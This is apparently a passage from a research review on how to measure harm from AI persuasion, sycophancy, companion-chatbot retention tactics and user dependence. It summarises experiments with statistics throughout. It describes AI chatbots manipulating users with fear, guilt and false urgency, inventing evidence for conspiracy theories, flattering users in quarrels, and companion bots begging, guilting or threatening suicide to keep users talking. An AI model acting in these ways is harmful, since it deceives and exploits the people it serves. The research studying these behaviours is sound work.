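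In the policy studies, people considered proposals such as ending a tax break for private schools. They could sign a petition for their side and give part of a $3 or £3 bonus (₹180 in India) to a campaign group the researchers had invented. In finance, they divided an imaginary £1,000 or its equivalent between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra bonus on their plan. In health, they compared two fictitious supplements, one stronger and one gentler. They could ask to consult a health adviser and give up 20% to 100% of their bonus for a trial of three to seven days.

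The researchers scored beliefs according to where people started. Among people who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards, they counted those who crossed the midpoint of the scale. Among people who started neutral or on the same side, they counted those who moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end, for example from 60 to 80.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate | Odds ratio, AI told to manipulate against cards (95% interval) |
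|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
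| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who didn't. An odds ratio of 1 means the AI and the cards did equally well. If the interval includes 1, the difference could be due to chance.

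In finance, the AI changed beliefs and stakes. In policy, it changed beliefs and petition signing, but the researchers could not confirm an effect on donations. In health, only the version of the AI with manipulative instructions got more people to change sides than the cards did, and neither version had a detectable effect on payment. The version without those instructions strengthened people's views less than the cards did. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they took the form of reviews from focus groups. Participants also found the AI less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects.

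These figures measure changes in belief, and it is hard to call any of them a mistake. The policies are matters of opinion, and the researchers invented the funds and supplements, so a participant who moved her imaginary savings from the steady fund to the risky one had not adopted a belief that anyone could show to be false.

The payments are no easier to count as harm, and the finance stake was probably a good bet. British and American participants could stake an extra £1 or $1. It would double if their plan grew by more than 5% in a replay of past markets, halve if the plan fell by more than 5%, and otherwise stay the same. If the three results were equally likely, a staked pound would become (2 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = £1.17 on average. Staking loses money on average only if halving is more than twice as likely as doubling. The bet looked better still for cautious investors, because the steady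 fund was described as returning about +8% in a good year and about −2% in a bad one. A plan invested entirely in that fund would therefore either double the pound or return it.

The AI with manipulative instructions therefore persuaded an extra 10% of participants to take what looked like a favourable gamble. The stake is good evidence of influence, but it was probably an expected gain rather than a loss. There was also no actual payoff loss to calculate, because the replay never took place, as the researchers explained to participants afterwards.

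Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative cues in the policy conversations. They had another language model check each of the AI's replies for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning another group
- making people doubt the information around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency

At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the AI with manipulative instructions and 8.8% of replies from the other version, but the first version was not detectably better at changing beliefs about policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning a group and casting doubt on outside information were associated with more. These correlations don't establish that appeals to fear backfire, since the model may have used them with people who were already resisting.

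The counts are approximate. The automated judge was correct about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set. Even an exact count would only describe what the AI did, so researchers would still have to ask participants what they now believed.

### Why payments moved less than beliefs

The policy results are weaker evidence than they seem that the AI could change people's minds but not get them to donate, partly because few people donate regardless of what they have heard. Among those who read the cards, 12.1% donated, compared with 14.7% of those who talked to the AI with manipulative instructions, an increase of about a fifth. Petition signing also rose by about a fifth, from 33.6% to 40.3%. The increase in donors is smaller in percentage points because it started from a lower base, and a smaller difference is harder to distinguish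 from chance.

The studies were also too small to settle the matter. With about 1,200 people per group, they could reliably detect an increase of roughly 3.7 percentage points in the share of people who donated, but the observed increase was 2.6. When the two AI groups are combined, 14.6% donated, compared with 12.1% in the comparison group, and the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.2 to 4.9 points. The interval is not adjusted for the number of outcomes tested, so it does not prove that donations rose, but it is a good reason not to conclude that they stayed the same. In health, the share who paid rose by 1.3 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 3.9.

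A larger experiment did find an effect on donations. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had several AI models argue for real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the first of their two experiments, with 8,000 participants, talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral subject. It also raised the average donation to the organisation behind the petition by eight pence, or 4.9% of the bonus. Both effects were far too large to be due to chance.

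Small stakes are a less convincing explanation. People could donate £3 in the policy studies, three times the £1 they could stake in finance, where the AI did affect payments. What the money bought probably mattered more than the amount. A donation is a certain loss, whereas someone who has become more confident in their investment plan has a selfish reason to stake money on it. In health, people paid for a trial of whichever supplement they had chosen. Someone who switched from the stronger supplement to the gentler one had no obvious reason to pay more than before, so the AI could have changed many preferences without affecting payments.

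Participants might also have changed their answers to please the researchers, which costs money when donating but not when answering a question about beliefs. Comparing the AI with the cards gives some protection against this, because the cards were also one-sided and their readers could have felt the same pressure. In health, the AI without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did, which would be hard to explain as politeness. Still, agreeing with a chatbot after a long conversation may feel more natural than agreeing with a card, so politeness could account for part of the effect on beliefs.

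Payments would be a poor guide to beliefs even if larger samples measured them better. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 versions of their AI and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much each version raised support for a petition and how much it raised signing. With only 15 versions, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. But across the same versions, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with changes in support (0.87) and not with changes in signing (−0.15), so the comparison could have revealed a close link between support and signing.

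The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who had. An AI can therefore raise donations or signatures by mobilising people who already agree, without giving anyone a new belief. It can also change sceptics' minds without getting them to act.

### Conspiracy theories and corrections

The best evidence on clearly false beliefs comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. GPT-4o then argued either for or against the theory, and in the first two experiments it was allowed to invent evidence. The first three experiments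 had 2,724 participants in total.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (95% interval) | Fall in belief when it argued against (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 points (12.2–15.1) | 12.1 points (10.1–14.1) |
| Standard | 814 | 11.9 points (10.3–13.4) | 12.9 points (10.8–15.0) |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | 4.6 points (2.5–6.6) | 11.0 points (8.7–13.3) |

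In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it, a difference that the averages don't show.

Participants' pay in these experiments did not depend on what they believed, so a payoff measure would have recorded no harm. Their ratings of the AI would have been misleading as a measure of harm. In the first two experiments, participants thought the AI arguing for the conspiracy theory made better arguments, gave them more new information and was less adversarial than the AI arguing against it. In the first experiment, the AI arguing for the theory also increased their trust in AI by more than the other version did.

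Counting false statements would also miss some of the harm. Instructing the model to be accurate cut the share of false claims in favour of the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%, but belief still rose. With the standard model, belief rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate. An AI can mislead people by choosing suggestive true statements and leaving out the context.

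After the second rating, Costello and colleagues told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI might have used false information. A new copy of GPT-4o went through the earlier conversation with them and rebutted the false claims in it. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level.

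A false belief held for only a few minutes is easy to correct, at least for someone with a full record of the deception. Outside the laboratory, the correction may come months later or not at all. The experiments can't show how much harm the beliefs would have done in the meantime, and leaving participants deceived to find out would be unethical. A follow-up would reach only people who had already heard the correction.

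A fourth experiment, with 1,272 people and four newer models, also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Three of the models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for the theory. The share of people who would post in favour of the theory rose by less than nine points with each model, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them instead.

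Costello and colleagues take the gap between beliefs and posts as evidence that participants were not just trying to please, since those who were would have changed both. This is plausible but not decisive, because people may hesitate to put their names to a conspiracy theory even in an imaginary post. The gap also shows how much a measure of behaviour can miss, since many people had become more inclined to believe something false and their posts gave little sign of it.

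### Flattering advice

Some distorted beliefs don't harm the believer even in the long run, because the harm falls on someone else. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Their article in Science also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants on how this affects people.

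A preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two of the experiments in detail. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel and imagined being the person whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

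After the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the other one (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75). The differences in the imagined quarrels were larger, at 2.07 and 1.34 points. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these differences.

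These users lost no money, and they rated the flattering replies as better. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, they also considered the flattering and non-flattering AI equally objective. If anyone was harmed, it was mostly the friend, partner or colleague who would otherwise have received an apology. Neither a payoff measure nor the user's satisfaction score would include that harm.

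The experiments leave some doubt about how large the loss is. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to apologise and did not check whether anyone did. Both groups in the live experiment talked to an AI, so part of the gap may have arisen because the more critical chatbot made people feel less in the right than they would have with no advice. Nobody heard the other side of the quarrels in that experiment, so some participants may have been right all along, in which case an apology would have been kind but not owed. In the imagined quarrels, the flattered participants could be judged mistaken by the standard of the forum's verdict.

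### Opinions with no known right answer

Opposing sides seldom agree on which political opinions are correct, so a study can instead test whether the AI moves people in the same direction as a fair process of discussion would. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its example of such a process. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their views, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then give their views again.

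The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects including taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They assigned each of 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed one of the poll topics, and the rest talked about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll.

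The two sets of changes tended to go in the same direction for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). They showed no such relationship among people who had talked about travel. By this standard, the models' influence on average opinion looks broadly healthy.

The original polls reduced polarisation, narrowing the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the AI conversations left the gap about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, since a chatbot challenges people less than a group of fellow citizens does, but they did not test this.

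The method avoids deciding which opinions are correct, but it depends on accepting the polls as a fair standard. Someone has to choose the briefing material and the experts, and the results go out of date. An AI might also have information that the citizens in the poll lacked, so a difference from the poll results is a reason to investigate rather than proof of harm. Agreement with the poll doesn't rule out harm either, because the benchmark compares average opinions and not the reasons behind them. An AI that frightened people into the opinion they would have reached through deliberation would score well.

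The method also needs a poll on the same question, so Akbulut and colleagues could not have used these four polls to judge whether their AI had improved or worsened British opinion on facial recognition.

### Paying people to be accurate

Economists can measure belief with money by paying participants for accuracy, so that a false belief costs them money before the study ends. Researchers can ask each participant for the probability, p, that a claim is true, then pay a share of some maximum: 1 − (1 − p)² if the claim is true and 1 − p² if it is false. If an AI moves someone from p = 0.2 to p = 0.6 on a false claim, her payment falls from 0.96 to 0.64 of the maximum, a loss of one third.

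This rule also rewards honesty. If she really thinks the probability is q but reports p, she expects to receive

q[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q)(1 − p²) = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on her answer, and it is smallest when p = q, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

The same term gives the loss from overconfidence. If someone is 90% sure of each claim in a set but only 60% of the claims are true, p is 0.9 and the true frequency is 0.6. She loses an average of (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 of the maximum per claim, compared with someone who gives 60% each time.

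Paying participants for accuracy would have worked for many of the conspiracy theories. Someone whose belief began at 55% and rose by 13.6 points, the average rise in the first experiment, would have lost about 17 pence from a maximum payment of £1. Researchers could then have reported a payoff loss where there was none before. The payments would also have discouraged participants from changing their answers just to please.

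Researchers can pay for accuracy only when someone can check the claim. They can do so for beliefs about fund fees, vaccine trials or who won an election, but not about whether private schools deserve a tax break or who was to blame for a quarrel. They can sometimes pay for answers to related factual questions, such as how many pupils would leave private schools if fees rose, but people may agree on the facts and still disagree about the policy. The payment rule may also fail in practice, as the review by Danz and colleagues suggests. Payment can also change the behaviour researchers want to measure. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid for correct answers, people consulted a misleading AI less often.

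The experimenter also chooses the size of the loss. Moving from 0.2 to 0.6 on a false claim costs 32 pence if the maximum payment is £1 and £32 if it is £100. The loss also depends on the shape of the rule, so moving from 0.5 to 0.9, which is the same 40-point shift, costs 56 pence when the maximum is £1. None of these amounts depends on how much the belief would harm the participant outside the laboratory. She would lose the same sum for a false belief about the Moon landings as for a false belief that a lump doesn't need a doctor.

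## Lost time and dependence

A computer can record how long someone spends talking to an AI system, but not whether that time was wasted. Time is wasted when the person would rather have spent it on something else. If the woman with the savings plan enjoys an hour's conversation with her adviser and has nothing else to do, the length of the session does her no harm. If she wants to make dinner and stays five minutes longer only because the adviser keeps asking her questions, those five minutes are wasted.

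It can be unclear what someone would rather do, because their desires may conflict. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who wants a cigarette now but also wants to stop smoking. Similarly, a user may want to keep chatting at midnight but also want to be someone who goes to bed at eleven. A chatbot that serves only the immediate desire can waste her time without doing anything she objects to.

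Knox and colleagues treat time as a resource, like money or attention, that people need to get other good things. They count someone as harmed if she is worse off than she would be without the AI, or with a more responsibly designed one. Comparing two designs is often the more practical test for wasted time, because researchers only have to judge whether people would have left sooner if the chatbot had let them, not whether the whole conversation was worth having.

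### Keeping people after they say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) made this comparison for AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. The researchers first tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations with each app, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the 1,200 replies to these goodbyes.

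Chatbots on five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in 37.4% of cases, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. They complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something she would miss, or described physically stopping her. The chatbot on the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, never did any of this, which brings the share across all six apps down to 31%.

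The researchers then ran an experiment in which 1,161 participants each talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes. A message then told them the required time was over and asked them to send one of three ready-made farewells. The chatbot answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five replies taken from the apps. Participants could then click a button to end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes.

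Participants received $3, plus 17 cents for each extra minute. The researchers did not mention the extra payment beforehand, so that nobody would stay for the money.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Extra pay compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye (control) | 16 seconds | – |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 23 cents |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 13 cents |
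| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 11 cents |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 8 cents |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 7 cents |

All five replies kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. "One more thing" added 82 seconds on average, with a 95% interval of about 66 to 98. Measured by payoff, this reply benefited participants the most, because it raised their pay by about 23 cents. If the researchers had paid a flat fee, a payoff score would have shown no effect. In both cases, the score would be the same whether or not participants wanted to stay.

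### Did they want to leave?

After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt on reading the chatbot's reply, and how much fun they had thought it would be to continue. Expected enjoyment did not explain why people stayed longer. In a repeat of the study with 1,160 participants, those who heard about "one more thing" after a 15-minute chat expected no more enjoyment from continuing than the control group did (57 out of 100, against 58), but they were much more curious (68 against 52).

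Curiosity explained only part of the delay, however. In the repeat, De Freitas and colleagues could attribute only six or seven extra seconds to it. If the total effect was about as large as in the first experiment, most of it remains unexplained. Some of the rest may be the time it takes to type "what is it?" and read the answer. The enjoyment ratings are also limited evidence that the time was wasted, since they measure what participants expected, not whether the extra minute turned out to be pleasant.

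A more serious objection is that the farewells were scripted. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and someone who was enjoying the chat might have been glad of a reason to carry on. The control group sent the same scripted farewells, but the chatbot let them go, and they left after 16 seconds on average. The manipulative replies therefore caused the delay, but the delay could still have been welcome.

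The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing, 50 for each manipulative reply, and found that 75.4% of these participants restated their wish to leave. Some may still have been following the script, but remarks like "You can't stop me" suggest that many really wanted to leave.

This evidence is weakest for the "one more thing" reply, which kept people longest. The 75.4% is an average over all five replies, and only about a fifth of the conversations came from the "one more thing" group, so the average could be that high even if nobody in that group had repeated their wish to leave. Everyone in the group whose conversation the researchers classified showed curiosity, and someone who stays out of curiosity hasn't obviously wasted her time. But the researchers inserted the line automatically, so the chatbot presumably had nothing in particular to tell her.

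There is a stronger case that some other replies wasted people's time, even though they caused shorter delays. When the chatbot begged people not to leave, only 2% of those who kept writing were curious, while 54% replied politely and 21% were annoyed or uncomfortable. Being polite to a program that pretends to be hurt benefits nobody, and these participants took an average of 26 seconds longer to leave than the control group.

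Commercial companions also do this to people who are not following a script. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were 18 to 25, most of whom shared extracts from their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted online about their experiences, so the study shows that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

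Users' reactions may not reveal the most effective tactic. De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another 1,137 people and asked whether they would stop using an app that sent such replies. The begging and grabbing replies raised the intention to quit by 24 and 28 points out of 100. The "One more thing" reply did not raise it, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that watched only for complaints and cancellations would have little reason to remove that reply.

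Eighty-two seconds is a small loss, and it would not occur in most conversations. In three sets of chat records, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained a goodbye. If manipulative replies are as common as in the five apps, they follow 37% of goodbyes, and each would add about 40 seconds. That comes to about 2 to 3.5 seconds per conversation, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 hours over 100 million conversations. The estimate assumes that regular users react as strongly as people who see such a reply for the first time, which is doubtful.

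### Dependence, reliance, habit and attachment

Dependence is a growing need or drive to use a system, beyond what its benefits to the user explain. A single delayed exit doesn't make anyone dependent. Dependence is easy to confuse with three other things, none of which is necessarily bad.

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot every evening. He relies on it if he counts on it for something, such as help with his accounts. He has a habit if he opens it after dinner without thinking and would hardly notice if he stopped. He is attached to it if he is fond of it and would miss it. He is dependent if he feels a growing pull to open it but gets no more out of it than before.

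In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for emotional support. They call reliance excessive when it becomes compulsive, crowds out other relationships or reduces the user's autonomy, and they record harm separately. They applied these definitions to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, another companion app. At least one behaviour linked to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm in only 10.5%.

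Treating the behaviours as harm would therefore have produced a count of harmful conversations six times as high. The lower figure could be too low, because a user who loses sleep or neglects a friend may never mention it to the chatbot. People who donate their chats may also differ from other users.

Other researchers often ignore these distinctions. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that many used "dependence", "addiction" and "reliance" interchangeably. One study that set out to examine reliance actually examined emotional bonds, and another used "problematic use" to mean cheating and plagiarism. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they could not show whether anyone's need to use AI was growing.

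Spending doesn't separate these cases any better. A monthly subscription costs the same whether the user depends on the chatbot, is fond of it or just finds it handy. The fee would count as a loss in a simple payoff score and as a sign of value in most market research.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists describe a drive that outgrows its benefits by distinguishing liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the motivation to seek it out. The two usually go together, but *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes evidence that they can separate.

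In one set of experiments, researchers destroyed nearly all of the dopamine in the reward areas of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and drinking on their own, but they still licked their lips as normal rats do when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, so they liked sweetness without wanting it. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose and another for salt water. They said both were worthless, yet they kept choosing the cocaine.

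Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use can make the brain's wanting system more sensitive in vulnerable people. Cues such as the sight of a drug then trigger stronger urges, even if the person enjoys the drug less than before. By their account, only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. Their theory doesn't show that chatbots affect the brain as drugs do.

The distinction between liking and wanting is still useful for measuring harm, because satisfaction ratings measure liking, while usage and spending mostly measure wanting. If someone wants a product more while liking it less, a company that looks only at usage will conclude that the product is improving.

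### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether liking and wanting diverge when people use AI repeatedly. The study varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged its user to form a relationship with it.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a steering vector, v, which is a fixed list of numbers that makes the model's replies warmer when added to its activations and colder when subtracted. If the original activations are a, the altered ones are

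a + λv

where λ sets the strength. They used five values of λ from −1 to 1. At the top of this range, the model joked, claimed feelings and personal experiences, and showed an interest in friendship. At the bottom it was formal and impersonal. Written instructions could have produced similar differences, but in tests users could undo those by asking the model to behave differently. The steering vector was much harder to override.

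In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

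After the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by about three points over the month, but slightly more than half of the narrowing came from participants rating the cold versions higher.

Every week, participants also rated how sad they felt that their conversations were finished. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their measure of wanting. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Overall, it rose by 1.9 points a week, and it rose faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

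Sadness at an ending is an imperfect measure of wanting. A person may feel sad at the end of a good holiday without any urge to book another. Robinson and Berridge distinguish wanting from the distress of going without, which they don't regard as the main cause of addiction. The trial's question about whether participants would seek AI companionship again is closer to what Robinson and Berridge mean by wanting. Participants who had used the warm versions rated themselves about 6 points more likely to do so than those who had used the cold ones. Among participants who had only a single session, the researchers found no such difference a month later.

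### The people who wanted more and liked less

The researchers also estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each participant.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less fit the pattern of dependence, but this is weak evidence that nearly a quarter of users were becoming dependent. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a tiny rise in wanting and a tiny drop in liking are enough to put someone in this group. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% would show this combination by chance. The observed share is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

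The randomised comparison between warm and cold versions is more informative. The researchers express it as a number needed to harm, which is how many people have to be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

With warm versions, about one more person in every 23 showed the pattern of wanting more while liking less than with cold ones (roughly 25% against 21%, a difference of 4.3 percentage points). The evidence for this difference is moderate, since the 95% interval runs from about zero to nine points. Among people who discussed their emotions with a warm version, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one, about one more in every 11 showed the pattern. This difference of about nine points is much less likely to be due to chance, and discussing emotions with a warm version is closer to how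 people use AI companions. Both figures count the pattern itself as the "harm", and nobody checked whether it damaged people's lives.

At the end of the study, participants learned from a message that the researchers would shut down the servers. Participants could say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. Their wage was the same either way, so those who said goodbye spent unpaid time on it, which is a commitment comparable to spending money.

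Even so, 44% chose to say goodbye. They had reported far more separation distress than those who did not (66 points against 36), which suggests that the choice reflected real attachment. The choice was less useful for telling the versions apart, since the warm ones did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. This was partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 15.8% felt more negative about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

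Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the four weeks. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health compared with the cold ones (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Without a detectable improvement in health, the greater wanting is harder to explain as a response to a benefit. The warm versions did improve people's mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

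These results make it unlikely that warmth brought any large improvement in health. The conversations may still have had value for participants, 93% of whom said they had enjoyed the study. The results also don't show how participants would have fared without an AI, because everyone in the trial used one.

### What four weeks of scheduled chats can show

The researchers decided when participants talked to the AI and roughly for how long. Participants couldn't open it twenty times a day or stay up with it until three in the morning, which is how serious dependence would probably appear. They also earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, so their regular attendance is weak evidence of how much they wanted to use it. The trial could detect early changes in feelings but not compulsive use.

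Llama-3.1-70B was much less capable than the leading models when the trial ran in 2025. A more capable companion might hold people's interest for longer, which could increase both the benefits and the risk of dependence. However, the versions' warmth was realistic. In a comparison of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the typical 2025 model was about as warm as the trial's model at λ = 0.28. Attachment was strongest at λ = 0.5 and weaker at 1, so the warmest chatbot is not necessarily the most likely to create dependence.

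Comparisons between the two trials are less reliable than those within each, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session, as one would expect if repeated use builds attachment. But people who agree to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may already be more sociable, conscientious or interested in AI than those who agree to a single session.

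The same weakness affects a result about emotional conversations. In the main trial, people who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Emotional conversations may have done harm, or political ones may have done good. Compared with people in the single-session trial, the political group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. This suggests that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than being harmed, but only if the people in the two trials were otherwise alike.

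### Logs, intentions and questionnaires

Usage logs can fill one of these gaps because they record how people use chatbots when nobody schedules their use. They record how often someone opens a chatbot, at what hours, and how long they stay after saying goodbye, without relying on their memory. But researchers can't tell from the logs whether the person was glad to spend that time. The heavy users of Character.AI who were still using it intensively a year later might have been dependent, or might just have had a hobby they enjoyed.

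To learn some of what the logs leave out, researchers could ask people each morning how long they mean to spend with a chatbot and compare the answers with the logs. Most people underestimate how long things take, so a control group is again necessary. If people plan to spend 20 minutes but stay for 35 with a chatbot that discourages them from leaving and 28 with one that doesn't, the discouragement accounts for seven of the 15 extra minutes. People may still welcome some of those seven minutes if they changed their minds for a good reason.

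Intentions to cut down are more relevant to dependence than time spent. If a man says in January that he wants to use his AI companion less, but uses it more in February and March, he shows a drive that conflicts with his plans. Researchers need both his stated intention and his later use to see this conflict, because a usage log alone would show only that his use grew, and a single questionnaire would show only that he wanted to cut down.

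Dependence scales measure experiences that logs don't record, such as anxiety when a chatbot is unavailable. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review, counts at least seven such scales, each supported by only a few studies. Their items sometimes count benefits or attachment as dependence. One scale, whose items appear in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), includes losing track of time spent with the AI, which is a reasonable sign of a problem. But people also score higher on it if they agree that the AI helps them feel less alone, which is a benefit. A scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes regarding the AI as an emotional companion under "emotional dependence", although that describes attachment.

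Scales can also miss people who consider themselves dependent. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who said they felt dependent disagreed, on average, with the statements in the existing dependence scales. Only five of them used chatbots for companionship.

When asked what dependence meant, participants described turning to a chatbot constantly and for everything, using it to save effort, and handing over their learning, decisions or emotional problems. Many of those who felt dependent thought their abilities had weakened as a result. Questions modelled on drug addiction or romantic attachment would miss much of this.

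The scales may be right despite the mismatch, because some participants may have called themselves dependent as loosely as people say they are addicted to coffee. Researchers could test this by asking all participants to go without chatbots for a week. If those who call themselves dependent struggle much more than equally frequent users who don't, their answers reflect something that the scales don't measure.

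Milton and colleagues also found that the typical participant who felt dependent used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but that the two groups' sessions did not differ significantly in length. Some US states require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use, but a student who asks a chatbot forty short questions a day because she no longer trusts her own answers would never see it.

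## Loss of autonomy

Autonomy is a person's capacity to form beliefs and values, and to act on them, by their own reasoning. A student who no longer trusts her own answers may be losing some of that capacity. This loss doesn't have to cost her money, and in some cases it comes with a financial gain.

People use "loss of autonomy" to mean three things. First, an adviser may trick someone into a single decision, so that she makes it without weighing the reasons that matter. Second, someone may adopt values or act in ways that are not really his own, as when a man sends his girlfriend a chatbot's message in words he would never have chosen. Third, a person's ability to judge for herself may decline over months or years.

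Any of these can happen without the others. The woman with the savings plan could fall for one lie and keep her values and her ability to reason. Nobody deceives the man with the message, and he may still write well when he tries. A doctor can become worse at spotting tumours by relying on software that is honest and nearly always right.

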